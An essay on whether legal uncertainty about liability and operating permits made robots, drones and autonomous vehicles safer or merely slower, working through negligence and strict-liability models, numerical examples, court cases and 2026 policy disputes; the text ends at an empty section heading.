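# Did Legal Uncertainty Make Robots and Autonomous Vehicles Safer, or Only Slower?

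## What was uncertain, and how it could change a developer's choices

Legal uncertainty means not knowing in advance what the law will require or who will have to pay. The makers of robots and driverless vehicles have worked under it for decades. When a machine that steers itself injures someone, the victim might sue the manufacturer, the owner, the software supplier or the person who should have been watching. For most of this period, courts had decided too few such cases for developers to predict how the next one would go. Developers often didn't know whether they would be allowed to operate the machine at all. People who have studied the matter disagree about the effects. Some think the threat of lawsuits improved the engineering, some that it kept useful machines off the market, some that developers went where the rules were looser, and some that the law made little difference.

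Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of machine. Driverless cars use automated driving, in which a system does the whole driving task with no human watching, at least in some conditions. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. Delivery drones are small unmanned aircraft that carry parcels. Gunn (2026) reported in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* that Amazon was expanding its service to nearly 500 US cities in August 2026. Surgical robots move instruments inside a patient, usually under the control of a surgeon at a console, though some cut bone by following a plan. Care robots lift, monitor or keep company with people who are old, ill or disabled.

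### The legal terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under negligence, a maker or user is liable only if they took less care than the law requires. In a 2014 Brookings Institution paper, John Villasenor gives the example of a firm that sells fully automatic brakes after testing them only on dry roads. Someone hurt in a collision on a rainy day could sue for negligence, because any sensible maker would have foreseen rain. Under strict liability, a maker or user is liable for the harm they cause, however much care they took.

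Product liability is the maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. Villasenor's example of a manufacturing defect is a single car that leaves the factory with prototype software installed by mistake. The maker must pay even if its quality control was excellent. Design defects are harder to judge. If a car steers itself but expects the human to take over "on short notice", and the human reacts too late, the victim may argue that the car should have given more warning. Many US courts then apply a risk-utility test, which asks whether another design would have cut the risk without spoiling the product or adding needless cost. Nobody could have told the developer beforehand how many seconds of warning would be enough. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, including, in many states, one that the maker discovers only after the sale.

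"Strict" product liability is less strict than its name suggests. An influential 1998 restatement of US law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, tied design and warning defects to foreseeable risks. This brings liability for those defects close to negligence, which depends on the vague standard of what is "reasonable". In Europe, a new directive will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and according to the European Parliament's summary, it extends the definition of a product to software. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, manufacturers will owe compensation for defects regardless of fault, and claims are likely to increase. For a robot maker, the directive makes the law more burdensome but clearer about whether software counts as a product.

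Prior approval means that a machine may not be tested, sold or operated until an authority permits it. Preemption means that national law overrides state law, including state rules on lawsuits. In 2000, for example, the US Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* that a plaintiff could not claim under state law that a car was defective for lacking a driver's airbag, because a federal standard gave carmakers a choice of restraint systems. Preemption can free a developer from having to follow fifty different state permit systems, block an injured person's claim, or do both, depending on how Congress or the regulator words it.

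### Heavy liability, uncertain liability and missing permission

Complaints about "the liability problem" tend to mix several issues, two of which Smith (2017) separates in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*. Liability exposure is the amount a company will have to pay. If the company can predict that amount, it can include it in the product's price. Heavy exposure may still slow adoption, since a car whose price includes the cost of its crashes can look more expensive than an ordinary car whose crash costs fall on drivers, insurers and victims. Liability uncertainty is a lack of confidence about what the amount will be. An uncertain developer may hold the product back or price it for the worst case, and insurers may refuse cover or charge more. Smith offers these as possibilities rather than predictions, and describes the real effects of product liability on safety and innovation as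 unclear and contested.

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules so long as they are clear. In their model, vaguer law directly harms a firm by raising the chance that a regulator disapproves, and the firm gains little by slightly adjusting its compliance. In a 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that more uncertainty hurts firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that the chance of enforcement rises with the size of the departure from the rule. Otherwise, uncertainty can be harmless or even help firms.

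Permission to operate is a separate matter, because a firm without it earns nothing from its machine, however careful or well insured it is. In the US, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which most useful deliveries would require. The agency missed its September 2024 deadline for a proposal, published one in August 2025, and had until 7 December 2026 to finish the rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under federal review four days before that date. Meanwhile, Amazon and its rivals fly under individual approvals, which cover only some firms in some places.

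With cars, it is more often unclear what is permitted. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and they need an exemption for a design that departs from those standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one in the summer of 2026. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process, and that the federal regulator opened an investigation. The federal government was also still developing requirements in July 2026 for how an automated car should behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

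These distinctions also affect which remedy would help. A cap on damages reduces liability but may leave it just as unpredictable. A published safety standard can make liability more predictable without reducing it, but neither measure helps a firm that is waiting for a permit.

### What would count as safer, slower or moved

"Safer" should mean that a machine causes fewer or less serious injuries for the same amount of use (per mile, per flight, per operation) than it would have if the law had been clear. A falling accident rate alone doesn't show that legal uncertainty made machines safer. Smith notes that crashes killed more than 50,000 Americans a year around 1970 and some 35,000 in the mid-2010s, although by then Americans drove more than twice as far. But cars got safer for many reasons at once, and a robot maker's third model will usually be better than its first under any legal system.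 The public may also be no safer if driverless cars stay off the road, because people go on driving themselves.

"Slower" means that a machine reached users later, in fewer places or at a higher price than it otherwise would have. The rival explanation is that the machine did not work yet. In the 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles held by the US defence research agency DARPA, every entrant dropped out within ten miles, and no law could have made those vehicles ready to sell. If a machine works and would do more good than harm, delaying it for fear of legal costs is the most damaging form of what lawyers call a chilling effect.

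"Moved" means that a firm tested or launched in another state or country because the rules there were looser or clearer. Firms also move for sunshine, wide roads, cheap engineers and willing customers, so the comparison is between where the firm went and where it would have gone if the rules had been the same everywhere.

The fair comparison is between uncertain law and clear law that is about equally strict. Much of the public argument instead compares uncertain law with no law, which tests something different, and having no law would be much worse for an injured pedestrian.

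### Why a vague standard can produce too much care or too little

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986) is the standard treatment. Its mathematics had already appeared in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a working paper issued by the US Federal Trade Commission. They start with a firm that cares only about expected profit and faces a negligence rule. If the law requires the level of care that is best for society, and the firm knows what that level is, the firm takes exactly that much care. It would be liable for all the harm if it took less, and it would gain nothing by taking more.

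Now suppose the firm must choose before it knows where the court will draw the line. Let x be the amount of risk it runs, B(x) its benefit from running that risk, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the probability that a court holds it liable. The firm then maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the socially best level of risk, x₀, the gain to the firm from running slightly more risk is

(1 − F(x₀)) L′(x₀) − F′(x₀) L(x₀).

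The term before the minus sign is the extra harm that falls on other people because the firm sometimes escapes liability, which gives the firm a reason to take too little care. The term after it is the increase in the chance of liability multiplied by the full cost of the harm, and this pushes the firm toward too much care. Either term can be larger, so the firm may end up taking too little care or too much.

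Calfee and Craswell show that even when the standards courts might apply are spread evenly around the best one, firms may well take excessive care, because a little more care reduces the chance of having to pay full damages. Too little care becomes likely when the best precautions nearly eliminate the risk, since the expected damages are then small and firms gain little by avoiding them. Risk-averse firms lean further towards excessive care. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, says that firms usually take too much care unless courts' views vary a great deal.

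This argument depends on a negligent party paying "the entire bill". The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady objected that it should owe only for harm that proper care would have prevented. Schwartz retells Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. If the court wanted eleven feet and the club built ten, the club should not pay for a ball that cleared twelve, since the required fence would not have stopped it. On that view, an excessive standard does not produce excessive care, because the club would rather pay for the few balls that pass between ten and eleven feet than build higher. The only remaining temptation is to take too little care. Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle but suspects that courts charge for all the harm when they cannot separate what proper care would have prevented from the rest. Courts often cannot make that separation when a car drove a little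 too fast or software braked a little late.

Later work has not removed the ambiguity. Farmer and Pecorino (2024), in *Liability Standards with an Uncertain Outcome at Trial*, model courts that misjudge how much care a defendant took, and find that a policymaker may or may not be able to bring about the best level of care. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that less uncertainty tends to bring more compliance. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, see some benefit in a vague standard because it leads firms to take more care if care is cheap for them and less if it is expensive, whereas a sharp standard makes very different firms bunch at the same level.

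### A worked example

Suppose each accident a machine causes does $1 million of harm. With basic care, which costs nothing, the risk of an accident is 10%. Good care costs $30,000 and reduces the risk to 5%. Extreme care costs $60,000 and reduces it to 4%. The cost of care plus the expected harm is $100,000 with basic care, $80,000 with good care and $100,000 with extreme care, so good care is best for society. The firm makes $60,000 before paying for care or liability, and if a court holds it liable, it must pay for all the harm.

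| Case | Chance of liability (basic / good / extreme care) | Firm's expected cost (basic / good / extreme care) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear rule | 100% / 0% / 0% | $100,000 / $30,000 / $60,000 | Launches with good care, earns $30,000 |
| 2. Moderate uncertainty | 100% / 80% / 10% | $100,000 / $70,000 / $64,000 | Does not launch |
| 3. Great uncertainty | 50% / 45% / 40% | $50,000 / $52,500 / $76,000 | Launches with basic care, earns $10,000 |
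| 4. Lax place | 10% / 10% / 10% | $10,000 / $35,000 / $64,000 | Launches there with basic care, earns $50,000 |

Under the clear rule, the firm behaves as it should in the textbook account. In case 2, extreme care is the firm's cheapest option, but it costs $64,000, which is more than the product brings in, so the firm does not launch it. If the product brought in $80,000, the firm would launch it with extreme care, earn $16,000, and sell a machine with a 4% risk instead of 5%. The same legal uncertainty can therefore lead to a safer machine or to no machine, depending on how much the product brings in.

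Case 2 involves severity as well as uncertainty, because an 80% chance of liability despite good care means that courts mostly err on the severe side. If that chance were 50%, good care would cost $55,000, and the original firm would launch with it and make $5,000. The firm gives up only when the chance passes 60%. Kahan and Grady's rule would also lead it to launch. If the court demands extreme care, a firm that took good care owes only for the extra percentage point of risk, so its expected cost falls to about $38,000 and it goes ahead with good care. Strict liability would stop this firm even if there were no doubt about the standard of care, because good care would cost it $80,000, including the harm, against $60,000 of profit. Whether the public is worse off without the machine depends on what people use instead.

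In case 3 the verdict is nearly random. Spending $30,000 on good care saves the firm only $27,500 in expected liability, so the firm doesn't spend it, and the machine it sells is twice as dangerous as it would be under the clear rule.

The lax place in case 4 attracts the firm because liability there is light, and uncertainty at home is not needed to explain the move. Even compared with the clear rule, leaving is worth $20,000. Compared with case 2 it is worth $50,000, since at home the firm would earn nothing. If the home alternative was the clear rule, relocation replaces a 5% risk with a 10% one and shifts it onto other people. If the alternative was no launch, relocation brings into use a machine that would otherwise not have existed. (Models that let the firm choose when to launch, as well as how carefully, add delay to the list of outcomes.)

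Every answer to the question is therefore possible in theory, and modest changes in the numbers can lead to a different one. The answer depends on how developers judged their chances in court, how thin their margins were, and what they could do elsewhere. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how the people subject to them respond. Answering the question requires evidence of what developers actually did.

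## The case that the threat of lawsuits makes machines safer

In his Brookings paper, Villasenor argued that half a century of product liability cases had already given carmakers a "very strong set of incentives" to build automated vehicles safely, and that they needed no special protection. He disagreed with the worry, raised in American newspapers and websites in 2013, that lawsuits might keep driverless cars from ever going on sale. New legal questions would certainly come up, he thought, but courts could answer them as crashes happened, and companies could sell the cars in the meantime.

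*Driven to Safety* (2017) describes litigation as the most consistent and powerful force behind safer products. Its publisher, the American Association for Justice, represents trial lawyers, who earn their living from injury suits. The association expects that driverless cars will eventually warrant strict liability. Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped bring about the federal car safety law of 1966, still makes a similar argument. In June 2026, he wrote to Uber's chief executive that the public suffers deaths and injuries when companies escape accountability for dangerous products (Walford, *Ralph Nader to Uber*, 2026).

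None of them praises legal uncertainty itself. Villasenor thinks it does little harm, and the trial lawyers recommend strict liability partly because companies could predict it. Uncertainty can add safety only if firms take extra care because they can't tell what a court will hold them liable for.

### How a lawsuit could change a design

The argument starts with the manufacturer's financial incentive to fix faults. Suppose a fault in braking software will cause ten crashes over the life of a fleet, each costing the victims $200,000. If nobody can sue, the manufacturer gains only a better reputation by repairing the fault. If it has to compensate the victims, the repair saves it $2 million, so its engineers can justify any fix that costs less.

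The threat of lawsuits works only if injured people sue. They usually pay their lawyers a share of whatever they win. An Uber-backed ballot initiative in California, one of the targets of Nader's letter, sought to cap that share at 25% in car accident cases. Uber said more of the money would reach victims, while critics cited by Walford said lawyers would turn down serious cases they could no longer afford to bring. The trial lawyers also admit that proving a defect in a product as complicated as a driverless car costs so much that only people with the worst injuries could bring a claim. A maker whose cars cause many minor injuries might therefore pay for few of them.

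Courts also have to be willing to extend old doctrines to new machines. The American Association for Justice gives the example of David Larsen, who was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in 1964 when a head-on collision pushed the steering column into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design cars to protect people in a crash. The court disagreed, and from then on victims could sue over designs that made a crash worse as well as over faults that caused one. The association credits pressure from the courts for much of the later improvement in car safety, including seat belts, airbags and stronger roofs. But in 1966, two years before the Larsen ruling, Congress had given the federal government power to set binding safety standards, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from lawsuits. The effect of lawsuits is also hard to separate in the association's example of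 automatic lifts, because states were writing safety rules for lifts while courts held lift companies to the highest duty of care.

Lawsuits can also bring out facts that regulators have missed. Before an American lawsuit goes to trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents in a stage called discovery. In a 2013 Oklahoma case over a Toyota that had accelerated without warning, software experts testified that the car's source code contained bugs that could have caused it, though some people still dispute what made the cars accelerate. The jury awarded $1.5 million to the injured driver and the same to the family of a passenger who died. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. More recently, documents unsealed in litigation showed that between 2017 and 2022 Uber received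 a report of sexual assault or misconduct nearly every eight minutes.

Lawsuits can expose a defect that the threat of being sued did not deter, though, because a firm that expects to keep a defect secret doesn't expect to pay for it. The trial lawyers argue against letting carmakers regulate themselves by pointing out that General Motors hid a defective ignition switch for ten years and that at least 124 people died. But victims could have sued throughout those ten years, and that prospect did not make the company fix the switch.

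Insurers can turn the threat of lawsuits into a regular premium. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, found in 2012 that Volvo's automatic braking system reduced claims for injuries to other people by 33% on one model and 18% on another. An insurer with figures like these can charge less for the safer car. Villasenor expected that insurers might also demand the data needed to reconstruct what the software did before a crash.

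The threat of lawsuits can fail to make machines safer if someone other than the maker gets the blame. When aircraft got autopilots, people expected more suits against the companies that made them, but according to the trial lawyers' own history, pilots went on taking the blame and the cases that reached trial were mostly against airlines. The same could happen with cars that rely on a human to take over. In a 2015 federal study, people took an average of 17 seconds to regain control of a vehicle when asked, and a car doing 60 miles an hour covers more than a quarter of a mile in that time. If a jury blames the human for being slow, the maker saves money by keeping a human nominally in charge, whether or not that is the safest design.

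Strict liability would largely remove this way of avoiding liability, which is one of the association's main reasons for favouring it. In 2016 a video showed a Google car pulling out in front of a bus in California. Under strict liability, someone injured in such an incident would not need to know which line of code was responsible. The association nevertheless says strict liability "may not be necessary at this point" and that courts should continue case by case for now.

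Villasenor and the trial lawyers both oppose preemption of state lawsuits. Villasenor argues that Congress would have to write one set of liability rules for the whole country, so its mistakes would affect every state. He would protect carmakers only from claims over automation equipment that another company installed in their cars without their involvement. He also wants federal safety standards in the long run and expects state courts to use them as a benchmark.

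The argument had changed little by 2026. In *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), consumer groups objected to the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, as a needless assertion of federal authority. An insurers' trade association also wanted the states to keep deciding who pays for crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Congress had not overridden state liability law, and injured people continued to sue under it.

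### Strict liability and the return on safety research

Economists have studied which kind of liability gives a maker the most reason to improve its machine. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a single maker of fully automated cars that competes with many sellers of ordinary ones. The maker first decides whether to pay for research that would make accidents cheaper to prevent. It then sets a price, drivers decide which car to buy, and whoever controls each car decides how much care to take. The maker's care includes updating the software and keeping hackers out.

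A driver who buys an automated car no longer has to drive carefully or face liability for crashes. How much extra the driver would pay for this depends on the liability rule. Suppose careful driving takes effort the driver values at $3,000 over the life of a car, and still leaves $2,000 of expected harm to other people. Under strict liability, the driver would pay up to $5,000 extra to avoid both. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so the automated car is worth only $3,000 extra. Now suppose the maker has to spend $2,500 on care for each automated car, which leaves $1,000 of expected harm. The four possible combinations of rules then give these results.

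| Rule for the maker | Rule for human drivers | Most a buyer will pay extra | Maker's cost, including liability | Maker's gain per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | $5,000 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| Negligence | Negligence | $3,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
| Strict liability | Negligence | $3,000 | $3,500 | None: it would lose $500, so it doesn't sell |
| Negligence | Strict liability | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

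Replacing the human driver saves society $1,500 in care and harm, and the maker's gain matches that figure only in the first row. The same row shows why strict liability encourages research. A maker that found a way to halve the remaining harm without spending more on care would save $500 a car under strict liability but nothing under negligence, where a careful maker was not paying for that harm. De Chiara and colleagues find that negligence always leads to too little investment. Strict liability for everyone leads to the right amount, except where the improved car would appeal to a wider group of drivers and the maker would have to cut its price to reach them.

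The third row complicates the trial lawyers' argument. If automated cars were subject to strict liability while human drivers were liable only for negligence, fewer people would switch to automated cars than if negligence applied to everyone. Research could increase or decrease. To get the benefits in the first row, a legislature would have to make human drivers strictly liable too, which would be a much bigger change to the law.

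The result depends less on the maker's monopoly than on the assumption that only the maker can see the opportunity to invest. Negligence still produces too little research when the maker can charge each driver a different price. But if a court could also see the opportunity, and could treat a failure to invest as negligence, most of the disadvantage of negligence would disappear. The model also assumes that victims can't protect themselves. Where a pedestrian's own caution prevents many accidents, the case for negligence is stronger, because people who expect full compensation under strict liability have less reason to be careful. De Chiara and colleagues therefore suggest strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it has matured.

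The model also assumes that courts know exactly how much care is right and that everyone knows the rule in advance. It therefore compares two kinds of clear law and doesn't test uncertain law. The maker doesn't choose when to launch in this model, and models that include that choice can give the opposite result.

### Shavell's two cars

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, concludes that ordinary strict liability would do nothing for safety once every car is automated.

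In his example, two automated cars collide and each owner, A and B, loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. A could have bought a safer car for an extra $1,000, which would have reduced the expected number of collisions by 0.025. That reduction is worth $1,250 to society (0.025 × $50,000), so A ought to buy the safer car. But with no liability, A counts only his own losses, and he doesn't buy the safer car because it would save him only $625.

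Under strict liability, A pays for B's loss and B pays for A's. A's own loss is now covered, but he owes B $25,000, so an accident costs him the same as before. The safer car still saves him $625, and he still doesn't buy it. Making the manufacturers liable doesn't help either. In a competitive market, they recover these payments by charging owners a fee for each mile, and the owners receive compensation for their own losses, so A again faces a cost of $25,000 per accident.

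Shavell's remedy is to keep strict liability but send the money to the state. A then bears his own $25,000 loss and pays the state another $25,000 for B's. The safer car saves him $1,250, so he buys it. Together A and B bear $100,000 for an accident that did $50,000 of harm. They are strangers who choose their cars separately, so each must face the whole harm to make the right choice.

Victims would have to claim on their own insurance, which Shavell considers a cheaper way to compensate people than a lawsuit. Owners would also have a reason to hide collisions, since A and B could save $50,000 between them by not reporting the collision. He thinks the rule suits automated cars because their electronic records would make collisions hard to hide.

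Shavell's model seems to contradict the one by De Chiara and colleagues, but in their model the victims are not the people choosing the cars, so the compensation never goes back to the buyer. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability can work tolerably well in such cases, as when a car hits a pedestrian. His criticism applies to collisions between automated cars, and he expects it to be decades before nearly all cars are automated. He also assumes that buyers know how safe each car is and will pay for safety even when nobody is liable. If buyers can't tell how safe a car is, a maker without liability has less reason to build a safe one, and ordinary strict liability would do more good than his model implies.

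Shavell finds that if courts knew how safe a car should be, negligence liability would lead manufacturers to make cars safe enough, though people would travel too many miles in them. He doubts that courts could know this. A court would have to decide, for instance, whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how thoroughly a manufacturer should have tested a new material. Under strict liability, the manufacturer decides these things itself and pays if it gets them wrong.

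### Accepting liability as a sign of confidence

A maker usually knows more about its machine than a regulator does. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an essay in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes using liability to reveal that knowledge. A firm that believes its system is safe expects few claims and can afford to promise to pay them all, while a firm with doubts will try to avoid that promise. Waymo accepts liability for its driverless fleet, while Tesla tells users of its driver assistance that they are responsible. The essay interprets these policies as signs of how confident each company is in its system. It argues that states should refuse a permit to any operator that won't accept full liability for what its system does.

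The trial lawyers want something similar. Speaking for them, Hinkle (2026, *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*) told Maryland's legislators that he did not object to automated vehicles on the state's roads. He wanted the state to require each operator to hold a revocable certificate naming it as legally responsible, and to ban contracts that force injured people into private arbitration. Either proposal would add a form of prior approval to liability, so a firm could lose its permission to operate as well as its money.

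A firm's promise to pay for the harm it causes distinguishes safe firms from dangerous ones only if it costs the dangerous ones more. Suppose a permit that requires this promise is worth $5 million. If a safe fleet will cause $1 million of harm and a dangerous one $10 million, only the safe operator gains by accepting. But if the dangerous operator has only $2 million in assets, it can accept too, because it can't lose more than it has. An operator that mistakenly believes its software is safe will also accept. The promise is therefore evidence of what the firm believes, and is stronger evidence when the firm has a lot to lose.

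### Unpredictable juries and firms that cannot pay

Critics of this approach say juries are bad at judging unfamiliar risks. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury put two thirds of the fault for a 2019 crash on a driver who ran a stop sign and killed a young woman while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $42.5 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge let the verdict stand in February 2026. A figure like that is of little use to an engineer trying to put a value on a safety feature. Juries may also be too lenient on manufacturers. The trial lawyers complain that courts often clear the makers of industrial robots because a worker had ignored a warning or switched off a safety device.

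Strict liability partly resolves this objection, since the jury no longer has to decide whether the design was reasonable. The jury would still have to decide what caused the crash and how much to award for the injury. A promise to pay compensation wouldn't rule out punitive damages either, because those depend on how badly the jury thinks the company behaved.

In 2012 the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor raised a different concern, that strict liability might make smaller operators impossible to insure and leave the market to the largest companies. Changing Lanes treats this as the most serious academic objection and offers two replies. First, the common view in 1993 was that insurers would not cover systems such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead, unless legislatures limited lawsuits. No such limit proved necessary over the next 25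 years. Second, the essay argues that small firms suffer more from unpredictable verdicts than from a liability they have accepted in advance and can insure. It concedes, though, that $200 million in punitive damages would probably put a small company out of business.

The safety argument is also weaker for small firms. A start-up with $5 million that could cause $100 million of harm can lose only $5 million, so it has less reason to take care. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the cover is large enough and the insurer can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. When Nevada first allowed companies to test driverless cars in 2012, it required a bond of between $1 million and $3 million, far less than the $243 million verdict against Tesla for one crash.

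## The case that uncertainty mainly delays useful machines

An autonomous car that crashes less often than human drivers do can still cost its maker more in lawsuits than an ordinary car does. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, thought this might deter companies from developing such cars at all. They cite a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which the driver was the primary cause of 5,096 and a vehicle problem of only 130. Drivers and their insurers therefore pay for most crashes. A fully automated car has no driver to blame, so anyone hurt in a crash with one, whether inside it or in another car, is likely to sue its maker.

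Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes, each causing $100,000 in harm, and their makers pay for two of them. Automated cars would have 20 crashes, but their makers would pay for 18. Total harm would fall from $10 million to $2 million, while the makers' bill would rise from $200,000 to $1.8 million. A maker that can't pass on the difference does better by continuing to sell ordinary cars.

The maker can pass on the difference if buyers will accept a higher price. In this example the drivers' bill falls by $9.6 million, six times the makers' extra cost, so buyers who counted even a fifth of that saving would pay enough to cover that cost. Marchant and Lindor reply that people undervalue products that reduce future risks. That is probably true, but buyers would have to undervalue this product severely before the higher price put them off, especially if their insurance premiums fell.

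So far this argument is about heavy liability, since the bill would move to the makers even if everyone knew exactly what the courts would do. The figure of 18 is uncertain because no maker could know beforehand how many of the 20 crashes a court would blame on its car, or how much a jury would add as punishment.

### What a jury compares the car with

A maker whose car is safer than a human driver can still lose under the risk-utility test, because the question is usually whether a slightly different version of the same car would have avoided the crash. Engineers can design for the situations they foresee, so most crashes will come from situations they didn't. After a crash, an expert witness can nearly always describe an adjustment that would have prevented it, and the cost of that adjustment will look small compared with a death. Marchant and Lindor expect makers to lose this comparison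 almost every time, and they think the cost of many such cases could end development of the technology.

Their main precedent is a General Motors pickup truck with its fuel tank mounted outside the frame. Victims argued that this made fires more likely in side collisions. General Motors answered that any tank position makes some fires more likely and others less, and that the truck was safer overall than most vehicles on the road. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, but a Georgia appeals court threw out the verdict in 1994, so the case is better evidence of how a jury can react than of what manufacturers end up paying. Another jury awarded $18.5 million to a woman and her family because her passenger airbags had failed to open, although federal rules did not yet require carmakers to install them.

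Juries sometimes never hear evidence that a product is comparatively safe. Courts have generally stopped makers of all-terrain vehicles from showing that snowmobiles and motorcycles are just as dangerous. But in at least one case where the jury heard such evidence, the plaintiff won and still appealed, presumably because they thought the comparison had reduced the award. A maker of automated cars might therefore do better than Marchant and Lindor fear if judges admit evidence of the cars' safety record.

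Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, extend the argument to crashes that somebody else caused. An automated car can detect objects in every direction and, with laser sensors, in the dark. A victim can therefore argue in almost any crash that the car should have detected and avoided the danger. In December 2017 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, ran into a General Motors car that was driving itself in San Francisco. The police blamed only Nilsson, but he sued, and General Motors settled on terms that his lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a human had been driving the car.

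Marchant and Bazzi also discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because she was crossing an unlit road at night. But the car's sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. If the law requires only that the car match a human driver, Uber might escape liability for a death its own equipment could have prevented. If the law requires the car to do everything it is capable of, its maker faces a stricter standard than any driver does. Marchant and Bazzi think this stricter standard could keep self-driving cars off the road even when they are safer than the cars people drive now. Herzberg's relatives settled with Uber, so no court decided which standard applied.

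### Why jurors may be harsh

Jurors in a case about an automated car might be angry as well as sympathetic to the victim, for several reasons. People dread risks that they find strange or feel unable to control, whatever the actual number of deaths. Hindsight might also make jurors angry, because someone who knows that a van was hidden behind the lorry finds it hard to imagine an engineer who did not know. People also react strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm, even if it saves more lives than it takes. Psychologists call this betrayal aversion, and Marchant and Lindor think it could apply to a car sold as safer than a human driver.

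Marchant and Bazzi add that jurors dislike companies that weigh safety against cost. Developers of automated cars cannot avoid such tradeoffs. They have to decide, for example, how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one obstacle, because a car that brakes for every plastic bag will get hit from behind, while one that ignores bags may also ignore a child. If the engineers write down their reasoning, a lawyer can show the jury a document in which the company seems to put a price on a life. Fear of this could discourage the analysis that good engineering requires, or at least discourage recording it.

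Exaggerated safety claims and secrecy make matters worse for a maker, but it largely controls both. Marchant and Bazzi expect jurors to give some credit to a maker that complied with recognised standards or whose cars were clearly safer overall. They still conclude that punitive damages will be larger and more frequent than in past cases against carmakers.

When they wrote, hardly any jury had heard a case about automated driving, so they based their forecast on psychology and on lawsuits over other products. The punitive damages against Tesla in 2025 fit the forecast, but they come from only one verdict, in a case about driver assistance rather than automated driving. A harsh verdict also doesn't prove that anyone delayed a product. Developers would have to expect such verdicts and hold back because of them.

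Marchant and Lindor wanted legislatures to consider protecting makers from lawsuits, as Congress had protected vaccine makers in 1986 when it feared that litigation would drive them out of business. They accepted that this protection would weaken the incentive to make small safety improvements.

### Trial lawyers as the obstacle

By 2026, driverless fleets were on the road and critics had become blunter. In Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok accused the American Association for Justice of lobbying against driverless car legislation for nearly a decade. He pointed to Waymo's safety record of more than 220 million driverless miles, with 94% fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have caused in the same places. American car insurers pay out some $180 billion to $220 billion a year, and trial lawyers profit from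 suing over ordinary crashes. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) called the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars.

The political record is more complicated. Veronique de Rugy repeated the charge in Reason's *The people fighting technology that could save thousands of lives* (2026), but called the lawyers "junior partners" of the labour unions. She cited a count by Brian Chau, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for the Future. He found that unions made up 78% of the organisations opposing driverless vehicles and provided close to 70% of the money, though he conceded that his measures were imperfect. De Rugy also noted that serious crashes are rare, so Waymo's percentages are based on small numbers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blamed unions, trial lawyers and insurers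 for helping to derail federal bills.

Blocking a bill can cause delay even if it doesn't frighten developers. A national framework from Congress might have replaced the patchwork of state permissions, so whoever stopped it helped keep the law unsettled. The trial lawyers would answer that they were defending the right to sue, and that they accept driverless cars as long as people keep that right. Waymo drove its 220 million miles without the bills, so their failure at most slowed the spread of driverless cars to more places or more companies.

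Tabarrok's better argument is that lawsuits give manufacturers a "noisy, lagged, lottery like signal" about safety. A verdict arrives years after the design decision, and it depends on the jury and the county as well as on the car. An insurer with data from a whole fleet can instead adjust the premium as the car gets safer or more dangerous. Tabarrok would require every car to carry insurance regardless of who or what is driving, as a British act of 2018 does. Under that act, the insurer pays the victim without proof of a defect, then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault.

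This would help victims by getting them paid sooner. It would do less for a manufacturer worried about liability than Tabarrok suggests, because somebody still has to decide whether the software was at fault before the insurer can recover its money. The dispute moves from a jury trial to a negotiation between the insurer and the manufacturer, which will have to settle later crashes too. That should make the outcome more predictable, but the manufacturer remains liable for defects.

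### The cost of waiting

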